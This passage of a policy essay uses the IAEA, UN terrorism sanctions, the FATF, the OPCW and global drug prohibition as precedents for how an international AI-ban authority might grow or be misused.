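The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that countries did not divert it to weapons. Its checking role grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear power. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

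Each non-nuclear member signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and collecting camera footage. If the figures do not match, or a government will not explain something, the Director General reports to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can vote to find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members, the same five nuclear powers, can veto either.

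The IAEA is small, with roughly 2,500 staff, of whom a few hundred are inspectors. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or less than €1 million for each country under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2023 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations and spent over 14,000 days in the field, which averages about 38 inspectors on site worldwide each day.

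Member states also control the agency's money, so a director who tried to seize power would struggle to pay the staff. Members refused to raise the 2026 and 2027 budgets even in line with inflation, which left the agency with €51 million less over the two years than it had originally proposed. Many also pay late. The EU complained to the Board that members still owed €124.2 million of their contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total.

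### How Iraq's secret programme widened the inspectors' powers

Before 1991 inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, had a safeguards agreement and passed its inspections. After its defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the site they had been visiting. They had inspected the declared buildings and had no practical way to inspect the others.

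The Board first used powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and it asked governments to submit the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they could wait until shortly before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began taking environmental samples, because a swab from a wall can reveal uranium particles years after nuclear work has stopped. Wider powers required new law, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and relevant research, and let inspectors into more places, usually at a day's notice.

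The agency's mandate expanded in the usual way, with a scandal exposing a gap and the organisation getting new powers to close it. But each country had to accept the protocol for itself. In June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved it, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. The remaining states, about a quarter of the total, included Brazil, Argentina and Egypt.

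A smaller reform had a similar result. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a simplified agreement that exempts them from most checks. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that this was a weakness and rewrote the standard text, but the IAEA still listed 15 countries with the old version after the 2024 changes. It can only decline to draw a conclusion about whether those countries comply.

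Governments can also take powers back. The IAEA (2025) records that Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, applied it again from January 2016 under a deal with the major powers, and stopped in February 2021.

The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. A critic of a ban authority could fairly cite this as a temporary prohibition that became permanent, although members kept their right to withdraw. The agency has otherwise grown mostly by adding services, and now runs programmes on cancer care, food security, marine plastic and diseases that spread from animals to people. These are fairly far from its original purpose, but members asked for them, and they give the agency no power over anyone.

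### Iraq: one real case of capture, and one war without it

For several years after 1991, inspectors in Iraq had powers close to those Baruch had wanted. The Security Council, with the great powers in rare agreement, ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. IAEA teams and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, could go almost anywhere in the country and destroy what they found. Iraq had consented only because it had lost the Gulf War. The trade embargo kept in force to make it comply impoverished ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in their government's weapons.

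UNSCOM depended on staff and equipment lent by governments, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi security forces. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN and not for their home governments. The scandal shows that the strongest member can capture an inspection body and that other members may notice and respond, though in this case they did so only after UNSCOM had existed for most of a decade.

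The new inspectors arrived in Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was preparing for war. American officials said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa and had ordered aluminium tubes for enriching it. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents behind the uranium claim were not authentic, that the tubes were probably not for enrichment, and that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, wanted more months to resolve open questions about chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, without the Security Council's authorisation. American investigators later concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

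So the agency's most powerful member could not get the finding it wanted, despite considerable pressure. The United States also failed to block a third term for ElBaradei in 2005. In April 2002, however, an American campaign persuaded the chemical weapons inspectorate's member states to dismiss its head, José Bustani, in the middle of his term. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. An inspectorate's independence can depend on how easily members can remove its chief, and under the MIRI agreement the Council could recall the Director-General at any time, provided both founders agreed.

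But the agency's independence did not prevent the war. The United States had no need to capture the inspectors because it could ignore them.

### Iran: a finding, two wars and no inspectors

Iran's case began with uranium traces at places it had never declared. The IAEA's Board found in its resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (12 June 2025) that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to explain the traces. Three undeclared sites had been part of an organised programme that ran until the early 2000s, and the agency could not tell what had become of the material. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed the resolution, 11 countries abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 of 35 in favour. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States.

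Israel attacked the next day, 13 June, and its strikes continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the first day of the bombing and had to cancel.

The Board's finding summed up six years of correspondence and did not authorise force, although its timing could suggest otherwise. The Board wanted diplomacy, and Israel and the United States had their own intelligence and their own reasons for attacking. The vote may have made the strikes easier to defend in public. That is a milder form of misuse than capture, but it is hard to prevent by design, because any honest inspectorate will sometimes publish a finding that suits someone who wants a war.

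The IAEA then gradually lost its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June 2025 under a new law, citing its failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume, and by November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The agency's Board then passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and inspections stopped once more.

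On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. Eight countries abstained, and one more could not vote because it had not paid its dues (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new sanctions, so the Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). It contrasts this with 2006, when the great powers agreed and the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply.

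*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before November, the agency's inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Since June 2025 they had been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which they would normally check every month. That was enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They also did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening more attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), and members of its parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, 2026).

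In the same exchange, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. Iran was serving its own interests, but the risk is real because an attacker could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. A government that expects an attack therefore has a reason not to declare anything. The risk would be greater under the MIRI agreement, because its technical body would have to give its whole register of AI chips to the two governments best able to bomb them.

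Iran's experience offers little support for the fear that inspectors will come to rule the countries they inspect, since the IAEA cannot even get access. But the coercive prohibition did lead to war, and the war destroyed much of the knowledge that the inspectors had spent decades collecting.

### Why the inspectors never became rulers

Part of the explanation is physical. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can therefore count and seal a few materials at a limited number of sites, and most people will never meet an inspector. The NPT does not stop a university from teaching nuclear physics. An AI ban could begin similarly, with inspections of a few thousand large data centres. But the MIRI agreement would also restrict research and teaching, which the NPT does not,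 and computer chips have far more everyday uses than plutonium.

The agency also has no police, prisons or troops. Its inspectors cannot arrest anyone, and a government can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced. The agency's authority depends on consent, because a country that has not signed an agreement with it has almost no obligations to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

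Rivalry between the great powers also restrains the IAEA. If the agency served Washington, it would lose the support of Moscow and Beijing, and vice versa. The Security Council veto that now protects Iran from sanctions would also stop a faction within the agency from giving itself new powers.

These conditions have nearly always existed together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Iraq in the 1990s comes closest to a test, because it had not really consented and, at first, no great power would protect it. The embargo did Iraqis serious harm, and one state misused the inspectorate. Yet the inspectors never took over Iraq's courts, schools or press, and their mission faltered as Russia, France and China lost patience with it. Great-power agreement did not last nearly long enough for the inspectors to become a government. One country over seven years is weak evidence, but it suggests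 that control of weapons does not easily become control of everything else, even when the controllers are strong.

### Harmless because it was weak?

A critic of the AI ban can accept all of this and still object that the regime was safe only because it was weak. Since 1970 India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons, Israel has built an arsenal without admitting it, and South Africa built six bombs before giving them up and joining the treaty. The world survived these failures, but if the fears behind an AI ban are right, it might not survive a single ASI. The ban's designers therefore could not settle for an agency that members underfund, expel and ignore. They would want something closer to the authority Baruch proposed, a kind that no country has ever lived under.

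The history of the Baruch Plan supports this objection. Acheson, Lilienthal and Baruch believed that a single cheat could be catastrophic, so they proposed international ownership, punishment and an end to the veto. Governments accepted a milder system after they had become used to living with several nuclear powers. People who expected one illegal data centre to cause extinction would have the same reason to ask for more than inspections.

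The objection somewhat exaggerates the regime's weakness. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The agency deserves only part of the credit. American security guarantees made a bomb less necessary for Germany and Japan, and American pressure ended secret weapons work in Taiwan and South Korea. But the prohibition also helped keep the number of nuclear powers in single figures for half a century.

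Not every breach of an AI ban would be fatal. The limits in the MIRI agreement leave some room for error, so a hidden cluster slightly over the limit would be a violation but not a catastrophe. Nuclear safeguards leave a similar margin. Inspectors aim to detect missing material before anyone can turn it into a bomb, and they do not assume that every missing gram means a bomb. With a wide margin, a ban could tolerate some cheating and work without an all-powerful agency. But the margin would shrink as training methods improved. AI has become cheaper to train much faster than uranium has become easier to enrich, so the nuclear precedent is most useful for the early years of a ban.

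### Who would hold the force

Supporters of a ban reply that the agency would not need to be strong, because the great powers already are. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other countries in or else "sufficiently suppress other AI development". On this view, an AI ban would work as the nuclear regime does, with a modest inspectorate backed by the armed forces of a few countries, but those countries would be more determined.

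As an answer to the fear of an overgrown bureaucracy, I think the reply mostly succeeds.

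## Terrorism blacklists and money-laundering rules: how international enforcement mandates grew

The nuclear inspectors gained their wider powers slowly, and each country could refuse to accept those powers. Other international bodies have expanded their powers much faster. In a little over two years, the UN Security Council went from punishing one regime in Afghanistan to freezing the assets of named individuals anywhere in the world. A task force that seven governments and the European Commission set up to follow drug money now grades the banking and charity laws of almost every country. Neither body became a government, but both seriously harmed people against whom nobody had proved anything, and the corrections took between seven and fifteen years.

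### Why organisations outgrow their founding tasks

Mandates often grow simply because governments ask international bodies to do more. Reusing an organisation that already has an office, a budget and a working procedure is easier than negotiating a new one, especially after a shock. Powerful members may also find it convenient to act abroad through an existing body rather than in their own name.

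*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, a much-cited 1999 article by the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore, argues that international officials gain power independently of the states that employ them. Their authority comes from people's deference to impersonal rules and from knowing things that ministers don't. They use it to sort the world into categories, such as who counts as a refugee, and to define words like "development" and "security". Once officials and governments had agreed that human rights abuses and environmental damage were threats to security, outsiders had grounds to intervene in many more countries. One task also leads to the next. International advisers who train a country's police soon find that the country also needs judges, then prisons, then lawyers, then a new legal code.

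Barnett and Finnemore also describe how organisations go wrong. Officials may shape their mission to suit the rules and procedures they already have. The UN, for example, held elections in war-torn countries because it knew how to run elections, even where they were likely to make things worse. Exceptions may also become routine. The UN refugee agency once insisted that refugees go home only voluntarily and safely, then relaxed the standard step by step until involuntary returns became more common. Barnett and Finnemore offer this second example tentatively, and knew of no study of how exceptions become routine in international organisations.

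They use "pathology" to mean behaviour that defeats an organisation's own stated goals, so most of their examples show failure rather than domination. But the power to classify matters a good deal for an AI ban, because a small change in how the MIRI agreement's officials defined restricted research could make somebody's job illegal.

A sceptic could reply that the officials are only doing what strong states want. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, tested this with 630,500 job advertisements published by 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. A language model sorted the advertisements by the subject of the work. Liu then compared organisations outside the AI field before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Where the member with the largest economy had started to give AI more priority, the share of new staff's work that concerned AI and telecommunications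 rose by about 24 percentage points, relative to bodies with remote subjects such as livestock. There was no clear change where that member had not done so.

Some organisations also retreated from climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Over the next year, development bodies whose largest member economy was the United States cut the climate share of their new work by about 26 percentage points. Across all American-led organisations, the share fell by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

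Liu thinks officials usually act first, guessing what their leading member will value. Earmarked climate funding did not come before the climate hiring, and senior staff said in interviews that they acted on such guesses. Officials sometimes guess wrong or go too far. American officials under both Biden and Trump told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to return to economics.

The AI result depends partly on a judgement call, because Liu classed the United States and China as not prioritising global AI governance even though both had mentioned AI at the UN. Job advertisements also show what staff work on without measuring their power to coerce. A development bank can hire climate economists, for example, and still be unable to freeze anyone's account. Still, the study suggests that officials seldom expand their mandates far without a powerful state's support. That would make a runaway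 bureaucracy less likely at a ban authority, but it would not stop an expansion that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

International organisations can also grow without concentrating power. Jetschke and Standaert find in *When international organisations grow, power spreads* that as regional organisations gain authority, they divide it among more organs, which creates checks and balances. The Security Council's blacklist eventually acquired a similar check, but only under pressure from a court.

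### From the Taliban to anyone, anywhere

In October 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1267, which ordered the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden. The United States had indicted him the year before for the bombing of two of its embassies in Africa. If the Taliban refused, every state had to freeze their funds and ban their aircraft. They did refuse. A committee of all fifteen Council members would run the sanctions.

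In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and people associated with him. These measures would expire after twelve months unless the Council renewed them. In January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, the Council dropped the connection with Afghanistan, so the committee could now list anyone in the world whom it linked to al-Qaida or the Taliban. The Council also replaced the expiry date with a review, after which the sanctions would either continue or be "improved", so they no longer lapsed by default.

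A name proposed by a government went on the list if no other committee member objected within 48 hours. But removing it required all fifteen members to agree, so the government that had proposed it could keep it there indefinitely. Listed people could not apply to the committee directly and had to persuade a government to take up their case. Much of the evidence was secret, sometimes even from other committee members. Until December 2002, the rules did not allow listed people any money for food or rent.

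The Council went further on 28 September 2001, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. The resolution required every state to make terrorist financing a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them shelter and report on its progress to a new committee within 90 days. It named no particular country or person. Governments normally take on duties like these by ratifying a treaty. A treaty on terrorist financing already existed, but only four countries had ratified it. The Council copied the treaty's main provisions into an order that bound every state and had no end date.

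The Council did not define terrorism, so each government supplied its own definition. By 2012 Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries that had passed or tightened counterterrorism laws since the September 2001 attacks. Many of these laws were broad enough to cover peaceful opposition. Some of those governments would have passed or tightened their laws anyway, but they could now say that the UN required it. In 2004 the Council again ordered all states to pass laws, this time to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

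Following this precedent, the Security Council could impose an AI ban without a treaty that parliaments might reject. Nine votes and no veto would be enough to order every country to prohibit large training runs. Countries could not withdraw, because UN members cannot opt out of the Council's binding orders. Enforcing the ban would be harder. The committee that oversees Resolution 1373 has no power to punish anyone, and many governments submitted their reports but changed little.

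### Yassin Kadi's eleven years on the list

In October 2001, the UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with interests in Europe, to its terrorism blacklist. American officials alleged that a charity he had founded channelled money to al-Qaida. The European Union copied the list into its own law within days and froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

Kadi sued in Luxembourg and lost in 2005. The lower court held that the Security Council's orders took priority over European law, and that European courts could check them only against the few rules of international law that no state may break. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed this. It accepted that it could not review a UN resolution, but held that it could review the European regulation that carried one out. It ruled that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial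 review and to property.

Kadi's money stayed frozen. The judges had given the EU three months to repair the procedure, and in that time the European Commission sent him a short summary of the allegations, read his reply and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010, but the EU institutions and several governments appealed. The UN committee removed Kadi from its own list in October 2012. In the final judgment, in July 2013, the judges found most of the allegations specific enough to answer, but the European authorities had produced no evidence for any of them, because the committee had given them only the summary.

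National courts had mixed success. In January 2010 the British Supreme Court struck down the orders the government had used to freeze suspects' assets, because ministers had bypassed Parliament. About two weeks later, Parliament passed an emergency law restoring the freezes that were based on Resolution 1373. When a court objects only to the procedure behind a power, a legislature that wants the power can usually restore it by following a proper one.

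### The Ombudsperson

The 2008 judgment worried the Security Council because it meant the EU might stop applying the list. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official whom listed people could appeal to directly. At first, all fifteen members still had to agree to remove a name. Since 2011, any name the Ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council, neither of which happened in the first decade after the change.

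By early 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had completed 100 cases, granting 70 requests for removal and refusing 30, according to its report to the UN Security Council (2024). As a result, 65 people and 28 organisations had left the list. The next half-yearly report (UN Security Council, 2024) recorded one more removal and one more refusal.

People with a strong case are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified today, so someone who financed al-Qaida in 2001 and later broke with it can win. The 70 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the listings were mistakes. Still, for about a decade the people listed had no comparable way to make their case.

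The office is also less secure than a court. It was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, and one Ombudsperson, a Swiss judge, resigned in 2021 after complaining that the post's contract did not protect its independence. The office covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. Other UN blacklists have a weaker procedure, and names can stay on them for a very long time. According to a notice published alongside the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, another committee removed an entry on 5 October 2026 from the list for Saddam Hussein's government, which fell in 2003.

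The Council can remove people from its blacklist much faster when they are politically useful than when they are innocent. Ahmad al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaida's branch in Syria, took power there in December 2024. Over the next eleven months, the Council's committee granted all six requests for him to travel, and the Council then removed him from the list by a special resolution.

The list has almost stopped growing. At the end of 2025 it had 252 people and 89 organisations, and the committee had added only one name all year, according to the experts who monitor the sanctions for the UN Security Council (2026). The experts were unhappy about this. They wrote that the list had to evolve with the threat, and they did not call for a pause over its past errors. Governments have mostly not done what the experts wanted, though the committee did add two men on 26 March 2026, one announced in the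 UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) and the other in a second UN Security Council release that day. This fits Liu's account fairly well, since the officials would like to do more but the states decide.

### From drug money to charities

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from using banks to hide their profits, a problem that governments had just addressed in a new drug convention. FATF has a small staff in Paris, but no founding treaty and no inspectors with a right of entry. It published forty recommendations in 1990 and widened them in 1996 to cover the proceeds of other serious crimes. It added terrorist financing in October 2001, weeks after the attacks on the United States, and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. Member governments had always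 renewed its mandate for fixed terms, but in 2019 they made it open-ended.

About forty governments and regional organisations belong to the FATF, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules. Teams of assessors grade each country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as risky. Economists at the IMF estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The FATF can therefore do considerable damage without using force, and most of the countries exposed to it have no direct vote in its decisions.

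In 2001 the FATF declared that non-profit organisations were "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told countries to review their laws on the sector. Some charities had moved money for al-Qaida, but the rule covered all non-profits, and governments that disliked independent groups could present new controls as compliance. In the rule's first decade, assessors gave only a handful of countries their top mark for complying with it. The researcher Ben Hayes pointed out in a 2012 report for Statewatch, a civil liberties group, that these included Egypt under Hosni Mubarak and Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. The assessors were in effect rewarding both governments for keeping charities under tight police control.

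In 2016 the FATF withdrew the claim that non-profits were particularly vulnerable and told governments to focus on the groups at risk. Most of the pressure for this change came from a coalition of non-profits that collected cases and took them to FATF meetings.

The FATF took fifteen years to correct the rule, and some of the clearest abuses came after that. In July 2020 Serbia's money-laundering office asked banks for the transactions of 57 people and organisations, including investigative journalists and human rights groups. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but much of it dealt with ordinary associations. It let the interior minister suspend an association's officers if prosecutors charged them with terrorism offences. Turkish prosecutors had already brought such charges against many journalists and lawyers. Ministers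 said the FATF's standards required the law. When the FATF grey-listed Turkey the following year, it reminded the government to limit its supervision of non-profits to real risks.

In 2021 the FATF acknowledged that governments had misused its standards, and in November 2023 it rewrote the rule on non-profits again, with clearer warnings against disrupting legitimate work. It is hard to say how much repression the rule caused. Russia passed its law on "foreign agents" in 2012 without needing the FATF as a reason, and the Serbian and Turkish governments had other motives for harassing their critics. The FATF gave them a respectable explanation and a threat from abroad to cite to their own parliaments.

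An AI ban would let governments give a similar explanation, citing their duty to punish prohibited research as a reason to search a university department or a newspaper's computers. The international authority might object, but its inspectors would be looking for too little enforcement, as the FATF did for years, and would have less reason to notice too much.

### A vote to name the guilty

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces a treaty that took effect in 1997. Its investigators in Syria could establish that somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who. From 2015, a joint team with the UN named perpetrators, blaming the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate in late 2017.

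A former Russian spy had been poisoned with a nerve agent in Britain in March 2018, and Britain then called a special meeting of the treaty's members. On 27 June they voted 82 to 24, above the required two-thirds of votes cast, to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the majority was changing the treaty without amending it. An amendment would have failed, because a single vote against blocks one. The majority replied that the members' conference already had the power to ensure that states complied.

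The new team issued its first report in April 2020, and found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. The team cannot try anyone or impose penalties. It has not taken up other subjects, and its mandate has stayed close to what the members voted for. The members deliberately expanded the organisation's powers within clear limits, and the organisation became better at its original job.

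A determined majority could use the same method under the If Anyone Builds It draft AI treaty, describing a new power as an interpretation of an old one to avoid each member's veto on amendments. Negotiators could reduce this risk by listing the powers that only an amendment can create, and by letting a court settle disputes over whether a proposal needs an amendment.

### Who widened the powers, and who narrowed them

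Governments took all the decisive steps in these cases. Officials drafted texts and suggested names, but they could not have extended the Taliban sanctions worldwide or put charities under suspicion in 200 jurisdictions. Expansion by member governments is more dangerous than expansion by officials because it can be binding and can happen within days. Expansion by officials is slower and usually weaker, but it is harder to see because nobody votes when officials redefine a term or make yet another exception to a rule.

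The two kinds call for different safeguards. Budget control, outside audits and fixed terms can restrain officials, but they do little against members, who set the budget and appoint the auditors. A unanimity rule can stop a faction, but not members who are all frightened by the same event. All fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1373, seventeen days after the attacks. The MIRI agreement would need the consent of only two governments, and a near-disaster with AI could frighten both.

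The corrections came largely from outside the bodies that had made the mistakes. Kadi waited almost seven years for a court to rule the procedure unlawful and eleven to be removed from the list. He got both because the European court was independent of the Security Council, and because the EU was too important to the sanctions for the Council to ignore. People in countries without such courts benefited from the Ombudsperson, but they could not have forced the Council to create one. Non-profits could not challenge the FATF's rule in court, so they relied on publicity, and they waited about twice as long for a first revision as Kadi had waited for his judgment.

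Under a ban authority, a wrongly accused scientist might find help in the same places. A European court could refuse to apply the authority's decision, as it did for Kadi. But the Council could wait while judges argued about a frozen bank account, because the money in one account was not going to destroy a city. Officials who believed that an illegal training run might kill everyone would find it much harder to let a court in one member state release seized chips.

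## Global drug prohibition: escalating enforcement and lost civil liberties

Drug prohibition is the best evidence of what a worldwide ban can do to ordinary people, because it applies to so many of them. An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, and in most countries the police could have arrested them for it. By comparison, the UN's blacklist for al-Qaida and Islamic State has about 340 names. The drug-use estimate is the UN's, cited in *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) by the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of groups that oppose punitive drug laws. Drug prohibition began with rules for merchants, and after 76 years it required governments to make drug users criminals.

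### From merchants to users

Twelve governments signed the first drug treaty, the International Opium Convention, at The Hague in 1912. It dealt mainly with trade. Governments promised to control the production and export of opium and to restrict morphine and cocaine to medical and other legitimate uses. They promised only to consider whether to make possession an offence. Later treaties added import certificates in 1925 and limits on manufacturing in 1931, to stop factories and wholesalers from supplying smugglers.

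The UN's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) merged most of these treaties. It sorts drugs into schedules by how strictly states must control them, and limits the listed drugs, including heroin, cocaine and cannabis, to medical and scientific purposes. A 1971 convention extended controls to LSD, amphetamines and similar drugs. The 1961 convention required states to punish possession but listed it among trafficking offences, so many governments concluded that the duty did not cover possession for personal use.

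The UN's 1988 trafficking convention closed that gap. Article 3 requires every member to make it a crime to possess, buy or grow drugs for personal consumption, "subject to its constitutional principles and the basic concepts of its legal system". A state may give users treatment or education in place of a conviction, so the treaty does not require prison for them. It is much stricter about trafficking. Members must provide for penalties such as imprisonment, use their discretion to make enforcement as effective as possible, and consider the gravity of the crime before granting parole. Subject again to their constitutions, they must also make it a crime to publicly encourage people to use drugs.

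### A board without police

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors how states carry out the treaties. Its thirteen members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They check each country's estimates of the medical drugs it needs, visit countries, write confidentially to governments and publish an annual report.

*The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), an analysis by IDPC and GDPO, a research centre at Swansea University, explains what the Board can do when a government breaks the rules. The Board can ask for an explanation, then call on the government to change course, then propose a study inside the country, though the government can reject the Board's experts without giving a reason. Finally, the Board can report the country to the other members and recommend that they stop trading lawful drugs with it. The Board has never recommended such an embargo, and members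 could ignore one. An embargo on imports would also mostly hurt sick people. By one estimate, the Board had threatened governments with action only about five times by 2012.

Governments kept the Board weak on purpose. A 1953 protocol had allowed its predecessor to impose a binding embargo on opium, and some delegates wanted the 1961 treaty to give the Board the same power. Many states, most loudly the Soviet Union, objected that this would infringe their sovereignty, amid talk that the Board would gain the "powers of a super-government". The United States tried again in 1972, the year after President Nixon declared drug abuse the country's chief enemy. Its delegates called drug abuse a deadly threat and asked for a mandatory embargo, but they lost for much the same reasons. As with the Baruch Plan, the strongest state wanted a coercive world body and other states refused to create one.

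### The force came from Washington

The United States also used aid and loans to put pressure on other countries. Under a 1986 law, the president had to certify every year that each major drug-producing or transit country was cooperating fully. A country that was not certified lost most American aid, and American officials voted against its loans at the World Bank and other development banks. Congress later tied the test to the goals of the 1988 convention, so countries that depended on American money faced a penalty that the treaty itself did not contain.

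The United States refused to certify Colombia in 1996 and 1997, after its president, Ernesto Samper, faced accusations that the Cali cartel had funded his election campaign. In those two years Colombia passed a tougher law on seizing criminals' assets and lifted its constitutional ban on extraditing its citizens.

Bolivia had passed Law 1008 earlier, in 1988, under heavy American pressure. The law denied bail to drug suspects and allowed people acquitted at trial to be kept in prison until a higher court reviewed the verdict. Some of them waited for years.

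Congress softened the certification rules in 2002, and the president now names only countries that have "failed demonstrably". Donald Trump named Colombia in September 2025 but waived the penalties.

### Prisons, searches, forfeiture and executions

Most crimes have a victim who may call the police, but in a drug sale both the buyer and the seller want secrecy. The police therefore have to look for drug crimes themselves, using searches, informants and undercover officers. Police in England and Wales stopped and searched people about 695,000 times in the year to March 2021. Roughly 69 per cent of the searches were for drugs, and about three-quarters of all searches led to no further action.

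The UN has estimated that over two million people were in prison for drug offences, about a fifth of all prisoners. Some 470,000 of them were there for possessing drugs for their own use. In the United States, the number of people in prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 41,000 in 1980 to more than 430,000 in 2019.

The 1988 convention requires states to confiscate the proceeds of trafficking and forbids them to withhold records on grounds of bank secrecy. American law goes further by allowing civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against the property rather than its owner, so it can take a car, a house or cash without convicting anyone. The police often keep the money. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the practice, counted at least $68.8 billion in state and federal forfeitures between 2000 and 2019. That total includes property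 taken after convictions and for crimes unrelated to drugs.

Governments executed at least 1,212 people for drug offences in 2025, 97 per cent more than in 2024, according to Harm Reduction International's *Record Spike in Drug-Related Executions in Exceptionally Brutal Year for Capital Punishment* (2026). These made up nearly half of all confirmed executions. Iran carried out 955 of the drug executions, or almost four-fifths (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The true total is higher because China, North Korea and Vietnam keep their executions secret.

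Drug control also harms patients. Many countries have much less opioid pain relief than they need. The INCB (2026) says a lack of raw material is not the cause, and it suspects that some governments underestimate their medical needs. Officials who had to approve large AI training runs for medicine could similarly underestimate the need for them, since they would get more blame for a dangerous approval than for a drug that nobody discovered.

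### The killings in the Philippines

Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines in 2016 after promising to kill drug dealers. Philippine law enforcement agencies acknowledged 6,252 deaths in the campaign that followed, according to Reuters' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC for alleged crimes* (2026). Human rights groups estimate that up to 30,000 people died, according to Inquisitr's *Rodrigo Duterte, 81, goes on trial at International Criminal Court* (2026).

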